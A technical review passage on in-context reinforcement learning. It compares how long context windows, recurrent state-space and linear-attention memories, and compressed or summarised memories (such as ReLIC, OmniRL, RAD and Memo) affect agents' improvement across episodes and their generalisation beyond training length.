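Agents trained for 52 million or 157 million timesteps did not improve with experience within a lifetime, and such improvement appeared only with more training. Between 262 million and 367 million timesteps of training, first-episode success rose by 2%, while success after 15 episodes rose by 10%.

The variety of training houses also mattered, because an agent that can memorise where everything is does not need to consult its history. Elawady and colleagues therefore generated many object arrangements for each of their 37 training scenes.

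The trained agent could also learn from demonstrations, although it saw none in training. It succeeded 5% more often when its window held 16 recorded shortest paths to other objects than when it held 16 of its own episodes. Long demonstrations had not helped the Adaptive Agent.

### Histories longer than those in training

Elawady and colleagues next tested a ReLIC agent with a window of 32,000 timesteps, enough for 80 episodes. The agent had trained for a billion timesteps on rollouts of 4,096. Its success rate stayed above 50% after 20 episodes and exceeded 55% after 80. Most of the improvement therefore came in the first 20 episodes, perhaps because they reveal most of what there is to know about one house. Running the same agent with a sliding window of 4,000 timesteps would show how much the older episodes contribute.

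An agent trained on rollouts of 64,000 timesteps also kept improving its success rate over 175 episodes. Algorithm Distillation's windows held only a few episodes, so its agents could draw directly on much less experience.

Good results at eight times the training horizon are unusual. The Adaptive Agent, which had trained on at most six episodes, stopped improving after about 13. *Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares two agents in a version of Dark Room with a penalty for unsafe behaviour. One trained on sequences of 300 timesteps (about 10 episodes) and the other on sequences of 1,500 (about 50). Both then played 50 episodes with a 1,500-timestep window.

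| Training sequence | Return at episode 10 | Return at episode 50 | Safety cost at episode 10 | Safety cost at episode 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 timesteps | 0.834 | 0.532 | 1.148 | 4.664 |
| 1,500 timesteps | 0.751 | 0.980 | 2.384 | 0.617 |

The first agent improved until its history grew longer than the ones it was trained on, and then it lost much of that improvement. Its whole history still fit in the window, so the extra history itself was harmful. Discarding everything older than 300 timesteps might have been safer for an agent like this.

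ReLIC may have avoided this problem because it encodes the episode number separately from the position within the episode, which never exceeds 500 however long the lifetime is. Shuffling the episodes also discourages the network from relying on their order, although training without shuffling reduced final success by only 3%. ReLIC's result may not hold for full-context transformers in general, since experiments with Memo, an agent that summarises its history, conflict with it.

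### Unfamiliar teammates and windows of up to 10,000 timesteps

Lengthening the context window can greatly improve performance when the shorter window barely covers an episode. In *Context Value Informed In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025), an agent trained with 400 timesteps of context scored 0.945 on a grid task called SimpleCrossing, while one trained with 200 scored 0.037. On LavaCrossing, the gap was much smaller, with scores of 0.921 at 400 timesteps and 0.832 at 200. In the standard versions of these tasks, stepping into lava ends the episode at once, whereas an agent lost among SimpleCrossing's walls can wander for hundreds of timesteps. A 200-timestep window may therefore hold several failed LavaCrossing episodes but only part of a failed SimpleCrossing episode.

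*Benchmarking the Limits of In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (Jing, Li and colleagues, 2026) used windows well past this point to test ad-hoc teamwork, which means cooperating with an unfamiliar partner. The benchmark uses the cooking game OvercookedV2, in which two players prepare and deliver dishes. Each player sees only the surrounding 5 by 5 cells, and the team loses points for delivering the wrong dish. The partner's policy stays fixed, so an agent could learn the partner's habits over many episodes. The training partners learned their policies through reinforcement learning, while the test partners followed hand-written rules.

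The benchmark includes tests of Algorithm Distillation and the Decision-Pretrained Transformer, which Lee and colleagues introduced in 2023. Like Algorithm Distillation, the Decision-Pretrained Transformer learns by imitation. It receives the current observation and a set of past timesteps from the same task, in any order, and learns to predict the action an expert would take. It therefore needs expert labels but no record of gradual improvement. In this benchmark, it adds an episode to its context only after the episode ends.

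Neither method improved noticeably over 100 episodes with a new partner. Averaged over all partners on familiar kitchen layouts, Algorithm Distillation scored 8.1 and the Decision-Pretrained Transformer 7.4, the same as random play. On unfamiliar layouts they scored 2.6 and 6.9, and random play scored 8.0.

Jing and colleagues then tried windows of 500 to 10,000 timesteps. An episode lasts about 100 timesteps, so the longest window could hold all 100 episodes. On one of the hardest layouts, where random play scores zero, Algorithm Distillation scored −7.9 with 500 timesteps, −7.6 with 1,000 and −8.8 with 2,000. The Decision-Pretrained Transformer scored −15.9, −13.8 and −8.7 with the same windows. Windows of 5,000 and 10,000 brought only modest gains. Longer windows helped somewhat on moderately difficult layouts but never produced strong improvement from episode to episode.

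Several other changes also did little to help. Larger networks gave small gains, and showing the agent its partner's actions had inconsistent effects. Replacing the transformer with a recurrent network made little difference. An offline version of AMAGO, trained on the same data to maximise reward, scored 8.3 on familiar layouts and 3.4 on unfamiliar ones. The agents did better with new partners trained by reinforcement learning, which resembled those in training, but still hardly adapted.

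The scores suggest one reason why extra history helped so little. On four of the six familiar layouts, both methods averaged exactly zero with the two least capable kinds of partner, so their windows probably contained almost no successes to learn from. With the most capable kind they scored 40, but random play scored 35 to 40 because the partner did the work, so remembering more episodes could not add much.

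The training data may also have been part of the problem. The source algorithm trained on episodes of up to 400 timesteps, but the saved histories include only the first 100 timesteps of each. Algorithm Distillation therefore had to imitate an agent that learned partly from events missing from those histories, and a longer window cannot restore them.

### Window length and task variety in XLand-100B

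*XLand-100B* tests far more varied tasks. Its main dataset contains learning histories for 28,876 XLand-MiniGrid tasks with up to nine hidden rules, and a simpler one covers 10,000 tasks with no rules. The researchers trained Algorithm Distillation with windows of 1,024, 2,048 and 4,096 timesteps on the main dataset, and also 512 on the simpler one. They encoded each timestep as a single token. Half of the episodes in the main dataset take 58 timesteps or fewer, so a window of 1,024 timesteps would hold about 18 episodes of that length, and one of 4,096 about 70. Early failures take longer, but the windows are still generous compared with the two to four episodes that were enough in the original experiments.

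The results were still weak. On 1,024 unfamiliar tasks, average return rose only from about 0.28 to 0.4 over 500 episodes, while the source algorithm finished training at about 0.9. Agents with 1,024-timestep windows did well on simple training tasks but worse as the number of rules increased. Poor generalisation can't explain this, because the network had already seen those tasks.

The researchers blame insufficient training. In a separate experiment with a fixed window of 2,048 timesteps, return on new tasks increased as the number of training tasks grew from 100 to 3,000. They made more passes through the smaller sets to keep the amount of training similar. One pass through all 28,876 tasks was clearly not enough, and they could not run many more. Greater task variety helped only when the network had enough training to learn from it. The evidence that window length limited performance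 is much weaker.

The Decision-Pretrained Transformer failed even on the simplest tasks, for a reason unrelated to context length. The researchers reproduced the failure in Dark Key-to-Door, where the agent sees its position but not whether it has already found the key. The transformer learned to reach the key and then got stuck, earning one of the two available rewards. When the observation included whether the agent had the key, it earned both. The transformer's context is unordered, so it doesn't show what has already happened in the current episode, and adding more timesteps of the same kind would not help. OvercookedV2 also hides part of the current state, which may have hurt the method there.

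### The cost of learning to use a long window

The table uses ReLIC's published settings to estimate how computing requirements grow with the window. ReLIC's transformer is small, with four layers, vectors of length 256 and 4.5 million parameters. The table assumes an update every 256 timesteps, as in both of ReLIC's main experiments.

| | 4,096 timesteps | 64,000 timesteps |
|---|---|---|
| Attention compared with the rest of the transformer, per timestep | about equal | about 16 times as much |
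| Stored keys and values per simulated house | 34 MB | 520 MB |
| Updates per rollout | 16 | 250 |
| Average number of times training processes each timestep | 8.5 | 125 |

Attention and storage are manageable at this size. ReLIC ran 20 simulated houses in parallel on each GPU, so the stored keys and values would take about 10 GB with 64,000-timestep windows. *XLand-100B* reports that one pass through the data on eight GPUs took 15 hours with windows of 1,024 timesteps and 11.5 hours with 4,096. Both runs used the same number of timesteps per training batch, and an efficient implementation kept attention fast. Testing took 20 minutes with the shorter window and 50 with the longer one.

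Long windows are harder to use with larger networks or agents that must act quickly, because each new action still requires attending to every stored key and value. In *LocoFormer*, Liu, Pathak and Agarwal (2025) trained a single policy to control many kinds of walking robot at 50 actions per second, so five seconds of experience fill 250 timesteps. They judged full attention too computationally demanding and used a Transformer-XL with an effective memory of at most 896 timesteps, or about 18 seconds. This was still long enough to learn from a fall. On a two-legged robot without ankles, five seconds of practice raised the score from 0.87 to 0.96.

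Collecting experience is the largest obstacle for on-policy training. Elawady and colleagues note that a typical navigation agent needs around 50,000 updates. With 32 simulations running in parallel and an update only at the end of each rollout, training would take over 6 billion timesteps with 4,096-timestep rollouts and about 100 billion with 64,000-timestep rollouts. Updating every 256 timesteps reduces the total to about 400 million for either rollout length.

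Partial updates need less experience but more computation. Each update changes the network, so the keys and values it computed earlier are out of date, and it has to process the whole history again. Over a 64,000-timestep rollout, it processes each timestep about 125 times on average. ReLIC reduces this computation by freezing its image-processing network and storing the results, so that only the small transformer has to reprocess the history. Even so, the billion-timestep run with 4,096-timestep rollouts took 12 days on four GPUs.

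AMAGO avoids some of this computation by reusing old rollouts, but it still has to fit each entire training sequence in GPU memory. A fixed limit can also affect what an agent learns to do. *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL* (2026) trains language models over several episodes within a 32,768-token window that must also hold their written reasoning. A run that exceeds the limit receives no reward, so training favours models that finish within the window over those that explore for longer.

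## Comparisons with fixed-size recurrent memory

A recurrent agent has no context window because it keeps a state of fixed size instead of a raw record of its history. No timestep is dropped because of its age, and the ten-thousandth action takes no more computation than the tenth. But everything the agent will need later has to fit in that state, and the agent has to learn during outer training how to store it. Recurrent networks have learned in context over thousands of timesteps, sometimes well past their training horizon. However, few experiments compare them directly with models that use long context windows, and some of the most striking results on recurrent memory come from tasks that involve no trial and error.

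### How a linear recurrence remembers

State-space models are recurrent networks with an especially simple update. At timestep n, the new state x_n depends on the previous state and the new input u_n:

x_n = A x_{n−1} + B u_n,

where A and B are learned matrices. A second equation, y_n = C x_n + D u_n, gives the output. Starting from an empty state and applying the update repeatedly gives

x_n = B u_n + A B u_{n−1} + A² B u_{n−2} + …,

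so an input from k timesteps ago still contributes, multiplied by Aᵏ.

If A is diagonal, each number in the state fades at its own rate. With a diagonal entry of 0.99, an input loses half its weight every 69 timesteps, and with 0.999, every 693. With an entry of exactly 1, inputs never fade and the state keeps a running total, which is enough for the four counters in the two-armed bandit. With an entry above 1, the weight of old inputs would grow without limit.

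*Structured State Space Models for In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Lu, Schroecker and colleagues, 2023) used S5, which stacks several layers of this kind with non-linear functions between them. A setting called Δ determines how much the state fades per timestep. It starts between 0.001 and 0.1, which gives a component with a decay rate of 1 a half-life of 7 to 693 timesteps. Outer training can then lengthen or shorten these half-lives.

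### Parallel training and the reset operator

An ordinary recurrent network is slow to train on long sequences because it cannot process timestep 1,000 before timestep 999. The linear update avoids this. Each timestep corresponds to a pair (A, B u_n), which means "multiply the state by A, then add B u_n". Applying a pair (P, p) and then a pair (Q, q) has the same effect as applying the single pair

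(QP, Qp + q).

This way of merging pairs is associative, so the grouping doesn't affect the result. A computer can merge timesteps 1 and 2 at the same time as timesteps 3 and 4, then merge the two results, and so on. With enough processors, the number of rounds in this "parallel scan" grows with the logarithm of the sequence length, so 4,096 timesteps take about 12 rounds.

On-policy training usually collects stretches of experience of a fixed length, which may begin in the middle of one lifetime and continue into the next. The state has to return to zero where the new task begins, but the original scan could not do this partway through a sequence. Lu and colleagues added a reset flag to each pair. When two stretches merge, the result depends only on the later one if it contains a reset. Otherwise they merge as before. Lu and colleagues prove that this operation is still associative, so the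 scan still works. For an in-context learner, the flag has to mark a change of task, not the end of an episode, because the state must carry over between episodes of the same task.

### S5 past its training horizon

Lu and colleagues tested improvement across episodes on a version of CartPole, in which an agent balances a pole on a moving cart. The agent cannot observe velocities. In each lifetime, random matrices scramble its observations and actions, so it must learn by trial and error what its inputs mean and what its actions do.

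Lu and colleagues compared S5 with a GRU, the baseline gated recurrent network, using lifetimes of 16 episodes in outer training and 32 in the test. Returns rose from episode to episode, and S5 continued to perform well after the sixteenth. The GRU did not, and Lu and colleagues conclude that it had overfitted to its training horizon. S5 also ran twice as fast as the GRU. They report lifetimes of up to 6,400 timesteps, which would be 200 per episode over 32 episodes.

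A fixed-size memory can therefore stay useful for at least twice its training horizon, but this task needs little capacity. Lifetimes differ only in the random matrices, and an agent that has worked out their effects has nothing more to store. The experiment also doesn't compare S5 with a long context window. Lu and colleagues included a transformer only in an initial test of recalling a single cue. It remembered well but ran so slowly on long sequences that they left it out of all later experiments.

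In a harder test, the agent controlled a randomly chosen simulated robot with scrambled observations and actions, and had up to 1,000 timesteps before the task changed. S5 scored higher than an LSTM, another gated recurrent network. S5 also did well on some robots absent from training, but failed to swing up a pendulum. Each task lasted a single attempt, so this experiment measures adaptation within an episode.

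### Mamba and a transformer on the same histories

Beaussant and Mounsif used Algorithm Distillation to train Mamba and a transformer of similar size on the same learning histories, a comparison missing from the S5 experiments. Mamba is a state-space model whose update depends on the input. With each network at its best context length, Mamba did better on all four simulated robot tasks. Its lead was small for reaching a target and running at a hidden speed, but larger for pushing an object and steering a four-legged robot.

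They then trained Mamba on stretches of different lengths. In the running task, it learned effectively only when the stretch covered the whole subsampled history. The four-legged robot also did best with the longest stretches. In the pushing task, short stretches worked very well and the full history worked slightly better. In the reaching task, a shorter stretch made learning faster.

Mamba's state stays the same size however long the training stretch is, so a longer stretch cannot have increased its capacity. If the state carried over throughout each test lifetime, the gains must have come from the longer training horizon. Some of the benefit that transformers get from longer windows may have the same cause. The results come from only three training runs per setting, and the running task had 15 training tasks.

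### Learning in random worlds

*Towards Large-Scale In-Context Reinforcement Learning by Meta-Training in Randomized Worlds* (Wang, Shao and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest test of recurrent in-context learning. Its agent, OmniRL, learns in artificial worlds with 16 to 128 states and five actions. The agent sees which state it is in, but each world has its own random transitions and rewards. Valuable states are very hard to reach through random actions, so the agent has to explore by building on what it has already found.

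OmniRL uses linear attention. Without the softmax, a network doesn't need to store keys and values separately, because it can add them all into one matrix:

S_n = S_{n−1} + v_n k_nᵀ.

Multiplying S_n by a query q returns the sum of all past values v_i, each weighted by k_i·q. Practical designs add rules for fading or erasing old entries. Wang and colleagues compared four of these designs and chose RWKV-7, which did about as well as Gated DeltaNet and better than the other two.

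The network has 18 layers with eight attention heads each. If every head keeps a 64 by 64 matrix, as is usual for RWKV-7, the state contains about 590,000 numbers. A standard transformer of the same width and depth would fill that space with the keys and values of 32 tokens. But a complete table of transition counts for the largest worlds would need only about 82,000 entries, so the state has enough room for a sufficient statistic if the network learns a good way to encode it.

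Outer training used 512,000 histories of 12,000 timesteps each, generated by several policies of varying skill. At every timestep, the network learned to predict what an optimal policy would do. The scores below are OmniRL's results on unfamiliar worlds, scaled so that random play is 0% and optimal play is 100%.

| States in the world | Best score | Timesteps to come within 1% of it | Episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
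| 16 | 95.3% | 2,000 | 29 |
| 32 | 90.3% | 6,500 | 47 |
| 64 | 91.3% | 7,700 | 25 |
| 128 | 80.2% | 36,300 | 100 |

The agent improves by trial and error over dozens of episodes without keeping a raw record of them. In the largest worlds, a conventional Q-learning algorithm reached only 73.2% after 1.8 million timesteps.

OmniRL did less well when outcomes depended on chance. On FrozenLake, a small grid task, it scored 99.8% when its moves always worked as intended, but 79.5% when the ice was slippery and moves often went astray. Q-learning scored 96% on the slippery version. On bandits, OmniRL scored 82.5% against Q-learning's 92.1%. Both tasks require an agent to average over many outcomes, so OmniRL's state may be losing evidence too quickly. Its outer training may instead have taught it to commit too early. The experiments do not distinguish between these explanations.

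#### Errors beyond 80,000 timesteps

The network's prediction error fell steadily as the history grew to 20,000 tokens. When Wang and colleagues extended the history to a million timesteps, the error began to rise gradually after about 80,000. Because no context window had filled up, the rise shows that the recurrent state failed to generalise to longer histories. To address this, they trained the network further on histories of 512,000 timesteps.

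The variety of training tasks also affected how much history the agent needed. Wang and colleagues trained separate networks on 100 to 128,000 different worlds, each with the same number of histories. On unfamiliar worlds, experience in context reduced the prediction error by at most 38% for the network trained on 1,000 worlds and by about 85% for the one trained on 128,000. But the more broadly trained network learned more slowly, even on worlds from its training set. It needed 5,200 timesteps to reduce its error by 80%, while the network trained on 100 worlds needed 880. A network trained on only a few worlds can quickly recognise one of them, whereas one trained on many has to learn more of each world from its history. An agent trained on more varied tasks may therefore need a longer memory.

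### Retention, rewriting and improvement

Much research on recurrent memory in reinforcement learning tests something other than improvement across episodes. The update inside an LSTM shows how the abilities differ. Each number c in its memory changes according to

c_n = f_n c_{n−1} + i_n z_n,

where z_n is new content and f_n and i_n are gates, which the network sets between 0 and 1 at each timestep. With f = 1 and i = 0, the old content stays as it is, which is retention. With f = 0 and i = 1, new content replaces it, which is rewriting. With both gates at 1, the new content adds to the old, so the memory can accumulate evidence.

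Improving at a task often requires accumulating evidence over many trials. With the earlier pair of slot machines, which pay out on 50% and 60% of pulls, an agent that remembers only its first pull or only its latest can pick the better machine 55% of the time. Ranking the machines reliably takes about 266 pulls. The agent also needs a way to choose which machine to pull while it is still unsure, and memory alone does not provide one.

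An agent with poor retention can also improve by trial and error if it keeps renewing what it knows, as in Dark Room, so good retention is neither necessary nor sufficient for improvement.

### Recalling one cue for up to a million timesteps

Cherepanov, Staroverov and colleagues (2023) state in *Recurrent Action Transformer with Memory* that they study the use of information within an episode. Their network, RATE, splits a long episode into segments and attaches a few memory tokens to both ends of each. When processing a segment, the network can read the tokens at the start, while the tokens at the end collect information to pass to the next segment. Another attention step, the memory retention valve, uses the old memory to select what to take from the new memory.

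Their main diagnostic is the T-Maze, in which the agent sees a cue at the first timestep, walks down a corridor and must turn left or right at the end as the cue indicated. RATE, trained on corridors of up to 900 timesteps, solved all of these lengths and still performed well at 9,600. When trained on only 150 timesteps, it succeeded at 900 timesteps 90% of the time with the valve and 61% without it, where guessing would give 50%. Without the valve, the memory gradually lost the cue over updates that had nothing new to store.

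The paper also gives a theorem with a lower bound on the share of memory kept after an update. The bound is 1 − √(2(1 − α/m)), where m is the number of memory tokens and α, at most 1, measures how well old and new memory match. With two or more tokens, the bound is never above zero, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that any memory is kept, and the evidence for the valve comes from the experiments.

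Cherepanov, Kovalev and Panov (2025), in *ELMUR*, pushed retention much further. ELMUR gives each layer a fixed number of memory slots and changes one slot per layer after every segment. It fills empty slots first, and then updates whichever slot has gone longest without a change:

new slot = λ × new content + (1 − λ) × old slot.

After k updates, the original content has a weight of (1 − λ)ᵏ. With M slots and segments of L timesteps, it loses half its weight after

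M × L × ln 2 / (−ln(1 − λ)) timesteps.

With ten slots, ten-timestep segments and a weight of λ = 0.1 on new content, a slot's old content has a half-life of about 660 timesteps. Yet ELMUR, with an attention window of ten timesteps and training episodes of three segments, solved every T-Maze up to a million timesteps long. A cue could last that long in two ways. If λ is 0, a full slot never changes, so it keeps the cue perfectly but can't be rewritten. If λ is above 0, each new write can copy the cue from the slot's old content.

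The T-Maze barely tests memory capacity because its cue contains only one bit. A robot task in which ELMUR had to remember an object's colour tests it better. ELMUR succeeded almost every time when it had at least as many memory slots as the task had segments, but much less often when it had fewer. In the main results, its success rate was 89% with three possible colours, 19% with five (about the same as random guessing) and 23% with nine. ELMUR and RATE both learned from recorded behaviour, and none of these tests gives the agent several attempts at the same task to learn from.

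### Replacing an outdated cue

Shchendrigin, Cherepanov and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Retention Is Not Enough to Master Memory Tasks in Reinforcement Learning*, tested memory rewriting with a chain of T-Mazes. Each corridor starts with a new cue that makes the previous one obsolete, so the agent never needs to remember more than one bit at a time. To succeed, it has to take every turn correctly.

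The table shows success rates for corridors of random length, up to ten timesteps each. Fast and Forgetful Memory stores traces that fade exponentially, and Stable Hadamard Memory uses a learned matrix to strengthen or weaken parts of what it stores. The last column shows the chance of guessing every turn correctly.

| Corridors | LSTM | Gated Transformer-XL | Stable Hadamard Memory | Fast and Forgetful Memory | Guessing |
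|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.57 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.98 | 0.16 | 0.06 | 0.00 | 0.13 |
| 5 | 1.00 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.001 |

Both specialised memories could hold a cue but not replace it at unpredictable times. When all corridors had the same length, Fast and Forgetful Memory solved nearly every version. A memory that fades at a fixed rate can suit one delay, but the LSTM can clear its memory whenever a new cue arrives. Shchendrigin and colleagues also compared the LSTM with simpler recurrent networks. A network without gates did worst, and a GRU performed better than that network but worse than the LSTM when the corridor length changed after training.

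The transformer's results are weaker evidence because it performs close to chance even with a single corridor, where nothing needs rewriting and the whole episode fits in its context. Shchendrigin and colleagues suspect that rare rewards made training unstable. On a simple task with frequent rewards, the same network succeeded every time, while the LSTM succeeded 52% of the time.

In a harder task, the agent had to track three coloured cubes that sometimes jumped to new places. This required updating some memories while preserving others, and every network scored zero. The task measures how well the agent tracks a changing scene, not whether its policy improves, although the agent goes through several targets in each episode.

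### Constant cost against capacity and trainability

A recurrent state saves the most memory when lifetimes are long. At two bytes per number, OmniRL's state would take about 1.2 MB however many timesteps have passed. A transformer of the same width and depth, storing all its keys and values, would need about 2.4 GB for 64,000 tokens. Training time also grows more slowly with a recurrent state. Wang and colleagues report that the time per training step increases only linearly with history length.

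Fixed-size recurrent memory uses constant compute per timestep, but long memories can still be hard to learn. In a linear recurrence, an input's effect on the state is scaled by Aᵏ after k timesteps, and the same factor scales the gradient that trains the network to store that input. If a diagonal entry of A is 0.99, the gradient from an error 1,000 timesteps later shrinks to 0.004% of its original size. A network that forgets quickly therefore gets little training signal to remember for longer. A parallel scan speeds up the computation but doesn't increase the gradient.

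In the RATE experiments, an LSTM trained on T-Mazes of up to 150 timesteps also solved longer ones, but one trained on mazes of 600 or more timesteps did no better than guessing. Cherepanov and colleagues suggest vanishing gradients or limited capacity as the cause. Limited capacity is unlikely, because the cue is a single bit and the same kind of network could hold it after training on shorter mazes. Poor training may also explain much of the recurrent baselines' weak performance in the Adaptive Agent and ReLIC experiments.

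One remedy is to train on short stretches and rely on the learned update to keep working over longer ones. Wang and colleagues carried OmniRL's state through each full history but cut the gradient every 2,000 timesteps, so the network could not be directly trained to store information for longer than that. It still made use of much longer histories, perhaps because adding an observation to a running estimate works the same way at timestep 50,000 as at timestep 500. When an event matters only once, 50,000 timesteps later, the network has no shorter version of the problem to learn from.

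A recurrent agent's memory capacity becomes the main limit when a task keeps producing details that the agent may need later. In ReLIC's house search, for example, a larger building with more objects would need a larger recurrent state. A recurrent agent has to choose what to keep as it passes each object, before it knows which one it will have to find, whereas a long context window can hold all the sightings until the robot knows its target.

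## Comparisons with summarised and retrieved experience

Some designs fall between recurrent agents, which update their memory at every timestep, and agents with long context windows, which keep every timestep in full. These designs keep a short window of raw timesteps and store older experience as compressed vectors or in a searchable archive. In most published tests, they have matched or beaten longer windows while attending to far fewer tokens. Much of the advantage seems to come from easier training rather than from remembering more. On robot-control and video-game tasks, even agents with an archive of every past episode did not improve by trial and error.

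### Compressing old timesteps into latent tokens

Recurrent Algorithm Distillation (RAD), by Ma and colleagues, adds a compressed memory to Algorithm Distillation. The agent has a working memory, which holds up to K recent timesteps in full, and a long-term memory of L latent tokens, which are vectors of the same length as the tokens for observations, actions and rewards. The policy transformer attends to both memories when it chooses an action. In Dark Room, K is 25 and L is 15, which makes a window of 90 tokens, compared with 240 for the standard Algorithm Distillation agent in the same experiments.

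When the working memory is full, a second transformer, the compressor, processes its K timesteps together with the current long-term memory z. Learned query tokens attend to this input and produce a candidate memory c. A gate then merges the two:

z′ = (1 − g) z + g (c + δ).

Small learned layers compute g and δ from z and c. Each number in the memory has its own value of g, where 0 keeps the old number and 1 replaces it. δ is a correction between −1 and 1. The agent then keeps only the last p timesteps of its working memory. With p = 5 in Dark Room, it compresses every 20 timesteps, or once per episode. The first time, there is no old memory to merge, so the candidate becomes the memory.

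The long-term memory is a recurrent state that changes once per stretch of experience instead of once per timestep, so an early step and the reward it led to can enter the summary together.

Outer training has two phases. First, the compressor learns to encode a stretch of history as latent tokens from which another network can reconstruct it. Then the policy, compressor and gate train together to predict the source algorithm's actions after a series of compressions. This trains the memory to keep what helps choose actions, which may be much less than reconstruction requires. Training begins with at most one or two compressions per sequence and gradually allows more.

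To limit computation, gradients pass through only the last five compressions in the grid rooms and the last six in Meta-World. That is about 100 timesteps in Dark Room, 210 in Dark Key-to-Door and 360 in Meta-World, or between three and a half and five episodes. Anything the agent remembers for longer depends on the learned update continuing to work, as with OmniRL. Ma and colleagues still name training stability as RAD's main limitation, because gradients must pass through repeated memory updates.

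### The bandit task with a gap

RAD did best in the bandit task with a gap. The short-window transformer had to explore again after the gap, and the long-window transformer coped only with the 50-timestep gap it had trained on. RAD did at least as well as the long-window transformer at that length, and it still matched UCB, the source algorithm, with gaps of 100 and 200 timesteps.

Two features of the task make it easy to compress. RAD's working memory holds 50 timesteps, the same as the number of pulls before the gap, so the first compression covers exactly those pulls. The observation also marks each timestep as a real pull or a distraction, so after the first compression the agent mostly has to keep its compressed memory unchanged when it sees the distraction mark. In the longest test it did this over four more compressions before the pulls resumed, compared with one in training, so the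 gate had learned to retain earlier memory. A task whose useful and useless timesteps looked alike would be a harder test of choosing what to keep.

The long-window transformer may have failed because of how it encodes positions. It learns a separate vector for each position in its window, and its training sequences were 450 tokens long. If those sequences always started at the first position, every pull after a gap of 100 or 200 timesteps had a position vector that was never trained. RAD's window never exceeds 165 tokens, so it used only trained position vectors, however long the gap was. A transformer that encodes relative distances, like Transformer-XL, might have performed better with the same uncompressed history.

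RAD also took the longest to train. It needed about 60,000 updates to reach its best performance, not counting 20,000 updates of compression training.

### Lower costs in the control tasks

The table gives the sizes of both agents' memories and RAD's computation per action as a fraction of the standard agent's.

| Environment | Standard window | RAD working memory | RAD latent tokens | RAD's relative computation |
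|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dark Room | 80 timesteps | 25 timesteps | 15 | 0.19 |
| Dark Key-to-Door | 100 timesteps | 52 timesteps | 60 | 0.42 |
| Meta-World | 400 timesteps | 80 timesteps | 60 | 0.07 |

RAD earned higher returns than standard Algorithm Distillation in both grid rooms and generally matched or beat it on the robot-arm tasks. How much computation RAD saves depends on the implementation. The published computation for the standard agent is about what a transformer of its size needs to reprocess its entire window for every action. Caching keys and values would avoid most of that work in both designs and probably narrow the difference in computation.

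RAD's weakest case was Dark Key-to-Door, where it needed four times as many latent tokens as in Dark Room and a working memory of slightly more than one episode. Two methods that use extra information scored higher: the Decision-Pretrained Transformer, which trains on optimal actions, and the In-Context Decision Transformer, which requires a desired return. RAD's lead over standard Algorithm Distillation is also less certain here, because RAD's policy trained on four times as many sequences.

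Ma and colleagues blame the sparse rewards, the difficulty of preserving useful information and the poor performance of the source algorithm. Lack of space is an unlikely cause, because the memory contains 60 vectors of 64 numbers each, and 163 bits are enough to record everything relevant about the key and the door. The agent apparently had trouble learning what to write to memory. In Dark Room, it adapted even with a very small long-term memory, and 15 tokens worked best.

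In Dark Room, updating the memory with the gate led to a higher median return and less variation than overwriting the old memory with each new candidate, adding the candidate to it, or scaling the candidate by a factor computed from the old memory.

### Summaries that accumulate

An agent can avoid overwriting its summaries by keeping all of them. Gupta, Yadav and colleagues (2025), in *Memo*, took this approach with ReLIC's house-search task and training method. Their agent, Memo, divides its history into segments of 256 timesteps. At the end of each segment, the transformer produces 32 summary tokens, and from then on the agent can attend to those tokens but not to the segment itself. After t timesteps, it attends to about

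32 × ⌊t/256⌋ + (t mod 256)

tokens, where the first term counts the summaries and the second the current segment. The memory still grows with the lifetime, but about eight times more slowly than the raw record. After 32,000 timesteps it contains 4,000 summary tokens.

At that point, Memo's stored keys and values took 52 MB, compared with 547 MB for a transformer that attended to its full history. Choosing an action took 5.3 milliseconds instead of 10.1. The total attention computation over a lifetime still grows with the square of the lifetime's length, but with a much smaller constant factor.

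Memo found the target 7.5 percentage points more often than the full-context transformer, averaged over 32,000 timesteps in unfamiliar houses. Its path-efficiency score was 2.5 points higher. An agent that could not attend to earlier episodes did much worse than either, so both were using their past experience.

The full-context transformer had access to everything in Memo's summaries and more, so it must have been worse at using its history. Gupta and colleagues also trained both agents with AMAGO in Dark Key-to-Door. The two reached the same peak return, but the full-context transformer's returns dropped late in training while Memo's stayed steady. Summaries may also filter out some of the noise from thousands of similar camera images, and ReLIC's attention sinks were designed to reduce that noise.

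Memo processes each summary twice, once to write it and again as input to later segments, so extra computation could explain part of its advantage. A version without the second pass performed poorly and got worse quickly beyond the training length. But the position numbers of the summaries also kept increasing in that version, which could have caused the same problem.

More summary tokens did not always help. Agents with 16, 32 and 64 tokens per segment did equally well in the training houses for the first 7,500 timesteps. In unfamiliar houses, 32 worked best and 64 worst, and most of the difference appeared after 6,000 timesteps. Gupta and colleagues suggest that the agents with the largest summaries overfitted to the training length and stored redundant information. Varying the segment length at random between 205 and 307 timesteps during training helped considerably.

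### Decline beyond the training length

Memo and the full-context transformer were both trained on lifetimes of 4,096 timesteps and kept improving until about 10,000 timesteps. Both then declined, and the full-context transformer's success rate fell further than Memo's. Neither had dropped older information from memory because of its age, so the decline came from how they used a longer record.

Gupta and colleagues then limited how far back each agent could attend. Memo kept only its latest 1,024 cached entries, which cover about 6,000 timesteps of experience. Its success rate held steady or rose slightly, and ended higher than when it kept every summary, so the older summaries were evidently lowering its performance. The full-context transformer did much worse when it kept only its latest 6,000 timesteps. Gupta and colleagues did not renumber the positions of the remaining entries, which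 may have hurt the transformer more than Memo because its position numbers had climbed higher.

Further training on longer lifetimes delayed the decline. The researchers took agents that had trained for a billion timesteps and trained them for another 500 million on lifetimes of 16,384 timesteps. Memo then kept its performance until about 24,600 timesteps, one and a half times the new training lifetime, and declined slightly afterwards. The full-context transformer kept its performance until the test ended, at twice the training lifetime, but its best scores were still below Memo's. Some of the improvement may have come from the additional training rather than the longer lifetimes.

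#### Why ReLIC seemed to generalise further

Elawady and colleagues reported that ReLIC's success rate was still rising at 32,000 timesteps after training on 4,096. Gupta and colleagues later used the same method and family of houses, but their full-context transformer peaked at about 10,000 timesteps, and they do not explain the difference.

Their list of settings shows that the full-context transformer's position encoding, like ReLIC's, represented the episode number separately from the position within the episode. They also kept ReLIC's shuffling of past episodes and its attention sink. These features therefore don't guarantee good length generalisation.

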